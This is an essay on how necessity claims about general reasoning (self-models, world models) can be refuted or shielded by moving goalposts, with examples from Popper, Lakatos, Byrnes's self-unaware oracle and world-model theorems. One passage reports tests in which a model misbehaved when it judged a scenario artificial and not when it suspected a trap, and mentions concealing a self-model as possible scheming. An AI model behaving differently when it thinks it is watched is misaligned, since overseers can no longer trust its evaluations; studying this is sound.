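# Moving goalposts and the falsifiability of claims about what general reasoning requires

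## What a necessity claim says and what would refute it

A necessity claim is a claim that every system able to do a certain range of tasks has a certain property. Writers often make such claims in debates about artificial intelligence, as they did earlier in the philosophy of mind. Some hold that reasoning requires a model of the world, others that it requires symbols that combine by rules, and others that it requires a model of oneself. People use these claims to predict what machines will never be able to do, and to infer from what a machine already does what must be going on inside it.

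Critics complain that defenders of these claims move the goalposts. When a machine does something a claim seemed to rule out, the defenders reply that they never meant that. In a related habit, called the AI effect, people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Sometimes the complaint is fair. But scientists often revise their claims for good reasons, and it is easier to accuse someone of moving the goalposts than to check whether they did. Judging either side requires knowing what was originally claimed.

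### What the claim has to fix

Take the claim that open-ended reasoning requires a self-model. Nobody could test it as it stands, because all three of its parts are loose.

"Open-ended reasoning" is the domain, the range of tasks the claim covers. It might mean proving new theorems, running a small business for a year, or keeping up any conversation at all. A program could manage one of these and fail at the others. "Self-model" is the ingredient. Broadly, it means information inside a system about that system, but the term has three senses in the literature, ranging from a bare tag on events the system caused to a representation of itself as a particular thing in the world. A robot arm could easily have the tag without anything like the representation.

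The remaining term, "requires", gets the least attention and probably causes the most trouble. It has at least four readings, which can be stated using D for the domain and M for the ingredient.

| "D requires M" means | What the claim rules out | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| M is logically required | Any conceivable system that does D without M | A coherent description of one |
| M is physically required | Any such system that the laws of nature allow | Proof that those laws allow one, at whatever cost |
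| M is required at feasible cost | Any such system within a stated budget of memory, time and data | One system within the budget |
| M is likely to arise in training | More than a stated share of trained systems doing D without M | A good sample in which M is rarer than stated |

A table could in principle list a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour. A machine that only looks up the conversation so far and prints the entry beside it has, on most readings, no self-model. If it counts as reasoning, it refutes the logical claim. But the table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the machine doesn't refute the claim about what reasoning requires with feasible resources.

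Each claim in the table implies the one below it, so a single working system that uses few resources and has no self-model refutes the top three but not the last. Three senses of "self-model" and four strengths of "requires" already make twelve different claims, even before anyone defines open-ended reasoning.

### One counterexample, many confirmations

With its parts fixed, a strict necessity claim has a simple form:

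∀x (D(x) → M(x)): for every system x, if x does D, then x has M.

Its denial is just as simple:

∃x (D(x) ∧ ¬M(x)): there is a system that does D and lacks M.

Such a system is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim. Confirming cases can't prove it, however many there are. Karl Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), used the old example of swans: no number of white ones justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, while a single black one contradicts it. Suppose researchers examine forty capable reasoners and find a self-model in every one. The forty-first may still lack one. The forty may also have self-models because of a shared origin, such as being human or being trained on human writing, and not because reasoning requires them. A system that has a self-model but reasons badly is not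 evidence for or against the claim, because the claim is that a self-model is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

The formula also lets us infer that x has M from the fact that x does D. So "D requires M" and "doing D is sufficient evidence of M" are the same claim, though people who accept the first often hesitate to accept the second. If someone holds that no machine can reason without a self-model, and then grants that a particular machine reasons, she must either accept that the machine has a self-model or give up the requirement.

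Researchers therefore need a way to detect M that doesn't rely on observing D. If the only evidence that a program has a self-model is that it reasons, the defender is assuming the claim in order to confirm it, and no counterexample could ever turn up. Critics have to show that a program that reasons lacks the ingredient, which is much harder than refuting "all swans are white" by finding a black one.

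### Four answers to a counterexample

Suppose someone claims that finding the way out of an unfamiliar building requires an internal map. An engineer then builds a robot that gets out of a hotel by keeping its left side against the wall, without storing anything about where it has been. Someone who still wants to defend the claim has four possible replies.

She can restrict the domain by saying she never meant hotels, only buildings with free-standing blocks in the middle. She can widen the definition of the ingredient by arguing that the wall and the rule for following it work together as a map, so the robot has one implicitly. She can reject the performance by saying the engineers tuned the robot on this hotel's floor plan. Or she can weaken the necessity claim by conceding that a map isn't required but saying that most good navigators will turn out to have one.

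Any of these might be right. The engineers may have used the floor plan, and a trial in a different hotel would settle it. Weakening the necessity claim is honest if she admits that she is now claiming less. Of the four, widening the definition of the ingredient makes the claim hardest to refute, because once a wall and a rule count as a map, it is hard to think of any device that gets out of a building without one.

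The critic has the same freedom. He can broaden the domain until walking down one straight corridor counts as finding the way, or narrow the ingredient until only a drawn floor plan counts as a map. He can also overstate what the robot did, or read "usually needs" as "always needs" and so refute a stronger claim than the one made.

### Why a claim can always be saved

Popper made the possibility of refutation the mark of an empirical theory. In *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of the same book, he called a theory falsifiable if it divides all conceivable statements of particular fact into two non-empty classes, those it permits and those it prohibits. The prohibited statements are its potential falsifiers. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has none, because it prohibits nothing. The map claim has many, but it loses them if its defender defines "map" so broadly that anything that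 gets out of a building counts as having one.

Popper granted the objection that a determined defender can always escape refutation. She can add an ad hoc hypothesis (one made up for the occasion), change a definition, or doubt the experimenter or the theoretician. Two of the four replies above, restricting the domain and widening the ingredient, are changes of definition, and rejecting the performance is a way of doubting the experimenter. Weakening the necessity is not on Popper's list, perhaps because it gives up the original claim. He concluded that whether a theory is empirical depends on how people treat it when a result goes against it, not just on its wording. So the same sentence about self-models can be testable or irrefutable, depending on which writer is defending it.

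It is so easy to escape refutation partly because no experiment tests a claim by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave an example from optics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a 1906 book. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced from this that a certain arrangement of beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He set it up, found no such bands, and declared Neumann wrong. But the prediction also depended on other assumptions, including that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's proposition if one used potential energy to measure intensity instead, so the experiment could not establish which assumption was wrong.

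A report of a program that reasons without a self-model would likewise rest on the assumptions that the tasks required open-ended reasoning, that the answers were not in the training data, that the method for looking inside the program would have found a self-model if there were one, and that the researchers were looking for the right sort of thing. A defender of the necessity claim might reject the program's performance on the grounds that the answers were in the training data. That may be reasonable. But Duhem's argument doesn't imply that she can always find an assumption to blame, and Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that it is a mistake to read him that way. The assumption she blames may be one that can be tested separately, and it may pass those tests.

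### Changing what a word means

The best-known example of an illegitimate rescue comes from Flew (1975), *Thinking about Thinking*, which imagines a Scottish chauvinist reading in the newspaper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, an English town. He declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday, the same paper reports something worse about Mr Angus MacSporran of Aberdeen. Flew remarks that the reader ought to withdraw his claim, perhaps replacing it with a weaker one about most or some Scots, but he instead says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

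His claim has lost its content. *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy*, from Fallacy Files, explains that "all swans are white" is an interesting but false claim about birds, whereas "all true swans are white" is true, but we learn from it only how the speaker uses the word "swan". In *Theology and Falsification*, an older essay reprinted by Philosophy Now, Flew described how a bold hypothesis can also lose its content gradually, through "a thousand qualifications", each of them small, without the person who holds it noticing.

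Adding the word "true" does not by itself make a defense fallacious, though. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a True Fallacy?*, argues that the move may be sound when the dispute is about classification or definition. In a paper on religious identity, Anderson adds that people often have an ideal example in mind, and that by inserting "true" they may be clarifying what they already meant. A defender who says "that was never real reasoning" could be doing this. Her case would be much stronger if she had described real reasoning before the machine appeared.

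Physicists have also turned laws into definitions, sometimes with good reason. Duhem discusses the law that a freely falling body accelerates at a constant rate. If a body fell with varying acceleration, physicists would say that something, such as air resistance, was obstructing it, so it was not in free fall. Duhem thought they would be right to say this, because the theory behind the law had already accounted for a very large range of facts and the search for obstructions kept succeeding. Few claims about what reasoning requires are backed by a theory that explains so much. Duhem also warned that no law is permanently protected from revision. For thousands of years, people treated the path of light almost as the definition of a straight line, until physicists grew tired of explaining away diffraction and rebuilt optics without the assumption that light travels straight.

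Mathematics offers a cleaner case because a counterexample can't be blamed on faulty instruments. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Imre Lakatos (1963) stages a classroom debate over the conjecture that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that starts by imagining the solid as a hollow rubber surface, cutting out one face, and stretching the rest flat on the blackboard. The next steps are to draw diagonals until every region is a triangle and then remove the triangles one at a time. None of the steps after the cut changes the total. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and adding back the missing face makes the total 2.

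The pupils then consider a cube with a smaller cubical hollow sealed inside it. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 4. One pupil calls it a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a definition that excludes it. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It saves the conjecture without teaching anyone anything about solids. His alternative was to go back to the proof and ask which step fails for the hollow cube. The first step fails, because removing a face from the outer cube leaves the inner cube as a separate closed surface, and the whole can't be stretched flat. So the pupils can limit the theorem to solids whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This also narrows the domain, but the reason comes from the proof. The new condition also classifies solids nobody had mentioned, such as a picture frame, which fails the condition and has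 a total of 0.

### When a revision is legitimate

Popper held that an added hypothesis must leave a theory more open to refutation than before. His example of a bad one was the proposal by Fitzgerald and Lorentz that bodies contract as they move through the ether, which he thought had no testable consequences and served only to explain away the Michelson–Morley experiment. It was testable, though less so than relativity, and Popper conceded his mistake in a later footnote after Adolf Grünbaum pointed it out. Even a careful critic can therefore mistake a testable hypothesis for an empty excuse. Popper allowed any useful change to a definition, provided that people treat the result as a new theory and test it afresh, but he forbade "surreptitious alterations of usage".

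Lakatos later shifted from judging single revisions to judging whole series of them, in work that began with *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). He called a series progressive if each new version predicts something the previous one did not and some of those predictions come true. A series is degenerating if the revisions only accommodate facts that other people have found. This is fairer to defenders than judging a theory by one setback, since a good theory may need several repairs. But it sets no point at which they should give the theory up. Duhem thought that logic could not set one and that scientists have to rely on "good sense". His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the particle theory of light with one correction after another and dropped it when Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, although strict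 logic would have let him go on.

The standard for all the following cases draws on these authors. A revision is legitimate if the person making it states it openly, has a reason for it independent of the counterexample, and derives from it a new prediction that could fail.

The defender of maps can revise her claim legitimately. She openly narrows it to buildings with free-standing blocks. Her reason is geometrical and would hold even if the hotel robot had never existed, because a wall-follower that starts beside such a block will circle it forever. She also makes a falsifiable prediction that any robot that gets out of these buildings will store a record of places. But a robot can get out using the Pledge algorithm, which heads in one fixed direction and, on meeting a wall, follows it while keeping a running total of the robot's turns. Her revision was legitimate, but the revised claim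 is false unless a single running total counts as a map.

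## The claim that capable reasoning requires a self-model

### An oracle with no "me"

In 2019 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a machine that would refute the claim if built. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes an oracle, a system that only answers questions, whose model of the world is good enough to invent new technology but includes no concept of itself. It would learn by predicting hidden parts of a body of data, perhaps everything on the internet. People would then query its model of the world. To cure cancer, they would ask for the most likely scenario in which a cure is discovered in the next ten years. If a scientist in that scenario combined two therapies, they would combine the same two. Byrnes thought such a system would be safe, because a program with no concept of itself seemed incapable of self-preservation or manipulation.

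His definition is more exact than most in this debate. A self-unaware system does not have itself, any part of itself or any consequence of itself as "specially-flagged entities in its world model". The flag matters because the world model may still contain a lot of information about the machine the oracle runs on. If that machine is a supercomputer in Mexico, the information may include news stories about it and perhaps even the oracle's own source code. The oracle can use this to predict what the supercomputer will do, as it would predict anything else, but it never identifies the program running there as itself.

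Byrnes gave three examples. One is a hypercomputer (an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power) running Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable rule that could have produced the data and favors shorter ones. Another is a future descendant of the language model GPT-2. The last is a program loosely modeled on the human neocortex, in which higher-level models predict which lower-level models will apply next. He noted that the resemblance has to be loose because a real neocortex can learn about itself by moving muscles and watching what happens.

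Byrnes later corrected the post twice. He had written that any system that takes an input, computes deterministically and gives an output is self-unaware, because a correct computation gives the same answer wherever it runs. A commenter pointed out that an agent trained by reinforcement learning (by rewarding its actions) can also be a deterministic program. Byrnes had used such agents as his example of self-awareness, so he added a note that the deterministic example was wrong by his own definition. He had also been sure that the hypercomputer's world-model would never include the statement that it is a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction. But the hypercomputer only selects the algorithm that predicts best, and Byrnes conceded that whether this algorithm is self-unaware is "not so obvious". Both times he kept the definition and gave up the example, whereas moving the goalposts would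 have meant changing the definition to save the example.

### Would it model itself anyway?

The same commenter's deeper objection was that a system that predicts the world often does better if it knows that it affects the world, so the systems Byrnes described would build self-models whether or not anyone wanted them to. The commenter made a partial exception for Solomonoff induction, which can't include itself among the rules it considers because those rules are all computable and it is not. The commenter thought the neocortex-like program sounded like a description of humans, who are self-aware. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but thought nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a design would produce one.

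Self-knowledge does help with some predictions. Suppose the oracle has published its cure for cancer and people now ask it to predict next month's medical news. A system that correctly identifies itself as the oracle in Mexico can infer that the Mexican oracle will announce whatever the system is about to output. Without a self-model, it has to model the Mexican oracle from outside. Byrnes accepted that it would do this imperfectly, since an exact simulation of itself would have to contain a simulation of that simulation, and so on forever.

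But a self-model helps only where the data reflect the system's own outputs. If a program learns entirely from text written before it first ran, nothing in that text depends on what the program did, so a self-model doesn't help predict it. The objection therefore leads to a testable prediction. If two programs predict old text equally well and only one has a self-model, that one should do better on events that its own answers influence, and no better on anything else.

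Another commenter suggested removing all information about the system from its data, but doubted that this would work in practice. The commenter had worked for a company that stripped personal information from its customer data to meet the European legal standard, and later found that it could still narrow each record down to three people on average. Byrnes answered that to learn how it affects the world, a system must know both what it is doing and what happens as a result. Cleaning the data removes knowledge of the results. He preferred to remove knowledge of what the system is doing, by labeling some variables as about the world and others as about the system, and verifying that the two never mix. Engineers could check this in code they had written by hand. A trained neural network has no such labels on its variables, so the complaint that nobody could tell in advance still applies to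 descendants of GPT-2.

Byrnes also defended a necessity claim in this discussion. A commenter had mentioned evolution as an optimizing process with no self-awareness. Byrnes replied that evolution does flag its "decisions", because DNA stores the mutations, and that a system without any such flags could not optimize anything. If DNA counts as a flag on one's own actions, the ingredient becomes so broad that it is hard to think of an optimizer that lacks it. The commenter objected instead that an oracle unable to optimize could not learn, and so would be ordinary software. Byrnes then narrowed his claim, saying that a self-unaware system can optimize its predictions but can't choose actions in the world based on the effects it foresees. The narrower claim is better because it separates the tasks that need the ingredient from those that don't and gives a reason for the difference.

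Another participant in the discussion specified that, to act on foreseen effects, a system needs a model of the world that leaves its own action open, so that it can compare the predicted results of different actions and choose one. Storing the sentence "I am running on this computer" is neither necessary nor sufficient for this ability. Anyone looking for a self-model should therefore examine how a system uses information, since finding such a sentence in its memory would show very little.

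Byrnes's main proposal is also hard to refute. He claims that a capable system without a "me" can exist, which a working oracle would prove. A failed attempt to build such a system doesn't count against the claim, because the next design might work, so refuting it would take something like an impossibility proof.

### Three senses of "self-model"

Byrnes's oracle has no self-model by his own definition, but if the term covers any information a system contains about itself, the oracle has one as soon as it reads about the supercomputer in Mexico. He and his critic could both be right about the same machine if they use the term differently.

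The least demanding of the three senses is an action tag, an internal state that separates events the system caused from events it only observed. Michael Timothy Bennett, whose work includes proofs that certain kinds of self are necessary, calls this a first-order self and says it lets a system learn about causes. A robot that sees a door swing open needs such a tag to learn whether pushing opens doors, but it doesn't need to know anything about its own abilities.

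A competence model is a system's information about what it knows and can do. A student uses one when she realizes she is weak on irregular verbs and opens the book at that chapter.

A situated self-model represents the system as a particular thing in the world whose outputs have effects. *Self-Awareness*, a proposal for testing language models, distinguishes self-knowledge from self-location. Self-knowledge is how much a model knows about the model that bears its name, and self-location is whether it acts on that knowledge as knowledge about itself. A model with only self-knowledge could correctly say what the model of that name ought to do next but not do it.

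A system can have a competence model without a situated self-model. Byrnes suggested recording his oracle as it performs a calculation, showing it the video, and asking how scientists might improve a system of this type. The oracle would then have information about its own strengths and weaknesses but treat them as facts about some machine. His definition of a self-unaware system rules out more than a situated self-model. He counted reinforcement-learning agents as self-aware because they represent their own actions, so even an action tag would disqualify an oracle.

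### Does learning need a competence model?

In another forum discussion about oracles, a commenter argued that a highly capable oracle would probably have to be good at modeling itself. The commenter reasoned that an oracle has to learn new things to answer hard questions, that learning is a form of self-modification, and that a system can't modify itself effectively, without damaging its own mind, unless it has good self-models.

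The doubtful step is the one from learning to self-models. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs only a measure of error. For each adjustable number w in the network, the training program computes

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error changes as w changes, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a tiny program predicts w times its input, and w is 2. Given the input 2, it predicts 4, but the right answer is 6. With squared error, L is 4 and ∂L/∂w is −8, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 2.8. The next prediction is 5.6. The program has learned something, and at no point did it represent what it knew or didn't know.

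The commenter could reply that the claim was about *effective* learning, which includes noticing gaps and filling them. But a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can do this with a single number for each photograph, by asking a person to label the ones where its probabilities are closest to even. If that number counts as a competence model, the claim may be true, but almost any program that outputs probabilities will satisfy it. If a competence model has to be more than that, the photograph sorter shows that a program can direct its own learning without one. The worry about damage has a similar answer. Networks can lose old skills when they learn new material, but engineers can reduce the loss by mixing old examples in with the new, which requires stored examples but no record of the network's abilities.

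None of this shows that a machine could learn as much as a good scientist, with feasible resources, without a competence model. A defender of the claim could also point out that engineers training a network notice what it does badly and collect more data for those tasks, so the competence model is in the engineers' heads. This is a fair reply, and it makes the claim more testable. A system would be a counterexample if it improved itself for years without such help and held no usable information about its own weaknesses.

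The commenter doubted that anyone could train a system to ask "where are the gaps in my knowledge?" without it also noticing that it could answer faster with more computing power. The commenter would be surprised by a concrete scheme for training a powerful oracle that was certain not to contain an agent-like process. The other person in the discussion had no such scheme to offer. The commenter deserves credit for naming a result that would be surprising, though certainty that a process is absent is a lot to ask of any critic.

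### Reflection, and the case of the rabbit

In *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, Thórisson (2021) makes the stronger claim that nobody will achieve general machine intelligence without reflection, by which he means a system's ability to explicitly inspect its current knowledge and past learning. The claim applies to systems that learn about any subject without a teacher, in a world with far more possible arrangements than they could ever list. A teacher is any outside aid aimed at improving that particular learner, so the claim doesn't cover a network whose engineers choose its lessons.

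Thórisson reasons that a learner meeting something new will form several hypotheses, many of them wrong, such as that flamingos are pink by nature or that their diet makes them pink. To improve, it has to compare the hypotheses against the evidence and keep the more useful one. Thórisson counts arguments for keeping one hypothesis over another as explanation. Making this comparison requires reflection, because the learner has to pick out each hypothesis separately from everything else it knows.

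Part of this argument depends on how processes are named. Thórisson says a learner must use abduction, or inference to the best explanation, to work out which of its knowledge bears on something new, "because this is what we call a process of this kind". He considers the objection that a general learner might use methods other than reasoning, and replies that any such learner must still have "the functional equivalent of a reasoning process". This reply broadens the meaning of reasoning. If anything that sorts better hypotheses from worse counts as reasoning, a general learner that doesn't reason is impossible by definition.

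Whether a system counts as a counterexample can depend on how "explanation" is defined, as with a scheme that Byrnes sketched in reply to a commenter and called unrealistic. A controller holds a vast list of possible world-models, none with an entry for "me", and assigns each a probability. After each new bit of data, it raises the probability of the models that had assigned that bit a higher probability. If two models start out equal, and one gave the bit a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the first rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. One could call this explanation, because evidence favors one model over another, or a counterexample, because the controller compares hypotheses without constructing an argument for any of them. Thórisson could fairly set the scheme aside on other grounds, since he had specified a world too rich to list in advance.

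The hardest case he discusses is the rabbit, which learns its way around a forest, though we don't usually think of it as explaining anything. He answers that rabbits do rely on internal explanations but need not be able to inspect the processes that produce them. The paper's abstract, however, lists "knowledge-generation processes" among the things a general learner must be able to represent to itself. He still requires the rabbit to have separate pieces of knowledge that those processes can work on, and he acknowledges that reflection comes in degrees. But he doesn't say how much reflection is required, and without a minimum nobody could show that a rabbit or a program falls short.

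Thórisson does make one prediction that could fail. Neural networks of the time learned in one long session and then stopped. He thought a future version might learn cumulatively, continually fitting new knowledge together with old, but only after significant modifications along the lines he describes. An ordinary network that learned this way without machinery for inspecting its own knowledge would therefore count against his prediction. He considered his own group's framework the only known approach to have demonstrated general learning of this kind. Since the group designed it on the same principles, its success doesn't show that other designs would fail.

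### Opponents and hostile environments

A different argument starts from dealing with other minds. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of a chess player who leaves a piece undefended and sees that the opponent hasn't noticed. The player makes the next move quickly and casually, because a long pause might reveal the mistake. To do this, the player needs some idea of what the opponent thinks the player is thinking. The author argues that training a language model to satisfy its users creates a similar pressure, because the model does better if it represents what they expect of it. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, may therefore be "convergent", meaning that it tends to arise in capable systems without anyone designing it.

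This is a claim about what is likely to arise, so a single capable system without a self-model wouldn't refute it. The step from strategy to self-model is also uncertain. A chess program with a clock could learn from millions of games that moving fast after a blunder wins more often, without representing anyone's beliefs. The argument is strongest for unfamiliar opponents in unfamiliar games, where this kind of learning would work less well, and weakest for tasks like proving a theorem, where there is no opponent to model. The author also admits that some primates live in large groups without developing human-like intelligence, and suggests that their diet could not support bigger brains, which biologists could check separately.

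The essay's main evidence comes from tests in which Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized a scenario as artificial and behaved badly anyway. It tended to misbehave when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, but not when it suspected a trap. The author infers that the model represents what people expect of it. But the author also holds that language models only ever predict the most coherent continuation. A program that does only this could continue a story about an AI under test without identifying itself with that AI.

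The author also discusses GPT-5.2, which preferred descriptions of itself as a mechanical process. The author warns against concluding from this that it lacks a complex self-model, because its developers may have trained it to play down its own intelligence, and adds that denying or hiding a rich self-model might even be an early sign of scheming. That could be true, but if both claiming and denying a rich self-model are consistent with having one, then what models say about themselves can't test the argument, and researchers would need other evidence.

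Another essayist extends the argument from opponents to environments, claiming that an agent must actively maintain a self distinct from its environment to act reliably when that environment is changing or hostile. The essayist reports trying to define "self" and "agency" in earlier drafts and giving up, but then describes the self as a process of self-production, which even a bacterium carries out when it regulates its own chemistry. A self in this sense need not include any representation of itself, so it isn't clear that the claim is about self-models.

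The essayist grants that the Go program AlphaGo may not need a self, because it plays only one game. The claim covered only agents that generalize, so this exemption wasn't invented to escape a counterexample. But the essay had introduced the need for a self through games of strategy, in which players must predict opponents who are trying to predict them, and Go is such a game. If AlphaGo can play it without a self, then strategy alone doesn't require one, and the argument has to rest on what happens when a system moves between many tasks. The essayist predicts that a system that keeps adjusting itself in this way will need some fixed point to keep the adjustments coherent, but calls the whole argument speculative.

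### Generality as a requirement

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, holds that general intelligence is all or nothing. On this view, part of a generally intelligent system decides how to adapt, and the system uses a learned response only when that part judges it suitable. This is close to requiring a competence model, and Ruthenis adds that directing such reasoning well takes some knowledge of one's own thinking.

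Ruthenis argued that the language models of the time lacked this ability. If a model is told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has probably never seen the word used as a variable. He supposed that the model fits the name and the number into slots prepared during training, and that everything else it does works the same way, with slots inside more abstract slots. In his view, it has no mechanism for developing new problem-solving modules.

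It is unclear what would count as a new module. If a model learns an invented game from a page of rules, Ruthenis could say that it filled in a very abstract module for learning games. He thinks the existing modules combine in enough ways to handle basically any prompt, so hardly any success could be evidence against his claim. A critic can also exploit this vagueness. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, changes its internal state as it reads, so the beginning of a page affects how it handles the end. If that is deciding how to adapt, transformers already do it. One could require a lasting change to the network's weights, but then a person who invents a method during an exam and forgets it by evening would not have been reasoning generally. Ruthenis says that the presence of general intelligence is very hard to verify from outside, and that some of the models'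 outputs make him nervously recheck his assumptions.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists a self-model among twenty-three structural constraints on general intelligence. Bakshi describes a self-model as the capacity to represent oneself as a subject with a history. He defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. He counts a property as necessary if a system without it would fall short of that definition "across some non-trivial class of domains".

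This test is too easy to pass. "Any domain" includes tasks about the system itself, such as recounting what it did last week and why. A system that can't represent its own history may well fail at those, so a self-model passes the test, but this doesn't show whether the system could prove theorems or run a business. By the same test, general intelligence would require a sense of smell if a system without one couldn't learn to judge perfume. Even the tasks about the system's own past may not need a self-model. A program with access to a log of last week's events could recount them without representing itself as the one who took part.

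Bakshi examines six of the twenty-three constraints in depth and calls the other seventeen, including the self-model, candidates. He expects some constraints to prove less fundamental than they look, or reducible to others. He also acknowledges that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. Humans are better than other animals at both introspection and reasoning, but a single case can't show whether one depends on the other.

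### The claims side by side

| Source | Domain | Ingredient | Strength | Refuting observation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Predicting the world well enough to invent technology | A specially flagged "me", including its own actions | Not required | None |
| Byrnes's critic | The same | The same | Likely to arise | None |
| Commenter on learning | Answering hard questions across fields | Competence model | Probably required | Would be surprised by a way to train a powerful oracle that surely contains no agent |
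| Thórisson | Learning any subject without a teacher | Reflection, to some degree | Required | None directly, but predicts that neural networks need significant changes to learn cumulatively |
| *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* | Strategic dealings with others | A model of itself that predicts its own actions | Likely to arise | None |
| Essayist on agency | Reliable action in changing or hostile environments | An actively maintained self, not defined | Required, but offered as speculation | None |
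| Ruthenis | Handling any environment | A part that decides how to adapt and can develop new modules | Required | None, and hard to verify from outside |
| Bakshi | Acquiring skills in any domain | A lasting representation of itself as a subject with a history | Required, as a candidate | Implied by his criterion: a general learner without one |

Because the ingredients differ, a counterexample to one claim may not count against the others. Suppose engineers build a program that learns any subject without a teacher and can inspect and revise its own beliefs, but doesn't represent itself as having a past. The program would refute Bakshi's candidate and fit Thórisson's hypothesis. A defender who had said only that general intelligence requires a self-model could then switch from Bakshi's sense of "self-model" to Thórisson's without rewording the claim.

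## Proofs that general agents contain world models

A theorem makes it harder to move the goalposts, because its author has to define every term before anyone can check the proof. The most developed proofs about what general reasoning requires concern models of the world rather than models of oneself. They are selection theorems, which show that any system that performs well enough on a specified set of tasks must have a particular internal structure.

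### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. They counted something as a model if it behaves like a coarser version of the system. They concluded that engineers who want a good regulator have to start by building a model.

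Their proof supports less than this. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so at most it shows that some good regulators are models. Even for those, it establishes very little. As *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains, Conant and Ashby showed that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have one fixed response to each state. They counted these responses as the model, but the response can be the same for every state. Suppose a greenhouse's temperature stays steadiest with the heater on full, whatever the weather. A heater with no switch is then a good regulator, and its single response counts as a model of the weather.

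### Fixing the terms

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a stronger claim, in response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that machines can behave intelligently without ever learning an explicit representation of the world.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions available in each. The transition probability P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. That last assumption excludes anything irreversible, such as breaking a vase.

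A goal consists of sub-goals to achieve in order. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and when they must occur, which may be now, at the next step, or eventually. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals it contains. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a ten-step repair or find an engineer and report the fault. This goal has a depth of ten, the depth of its longer alternative.

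An agent is any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, whether a neural network, a person or a printed table applies it. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The agent has to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

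Finally, a world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with a known limit on their error. These definitions make both the domain and the ingredient exact. Researchers can check for the ingredient by comparing the estimates with the true probabilities, without having to judge how clever the agent looks.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The first theorem is that anyone who knows how the agent would respond to each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

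|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, P = 0.5, so 2P(1 − P) is also 0.5. A perfect agent has δ = 0. At depth 51 the limit is √(0.5/50), or 0.10, and at depth 5,001 it is √(0.5/5,000), or 0.01.

| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0 | Largest error, δ = 0.5 | Largest error, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
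| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column describes an agent that may succeed only a hundredth as often as the best one. At depth 51 its error limit is 1, which doesn't constrain a probability at all, so we may learn nothing from its choices. At depth 5,001 they are as informative as a perfect agent's choices at depth 51. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

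The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and that the agent can also press a button. The agent is told to either press the button first and then see the door open more than k times in 25 pulls, or pull the lever first and then see it open k times or fewer. This task has depth 51 because each of the 25 pulls takes two sub-goals, pulling the lever and getting the right result, and the opening move adds one. The agent can't influence how often the lever opens the door, so its chance of success depends on which alternative it picks at the start.

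The chance of more than k openings is 0.81 for k = 5 and 0.66 for k = 6, so a perfect agent presses the button in both cases. For k = 7 the chance drops to 0.49, and the agent pulls the lever. Switching at 7 out of 25 gives an estimate of 0.28. An agent with δ = 0.2 could switch at 7 or 8, because at k = 7 the two alternatives are so close that the worse one is still good enough. The estimate would then be 0.28 or 0.32. The researchers only need to see the agent's first move for each value of k, not the 25 pulls.

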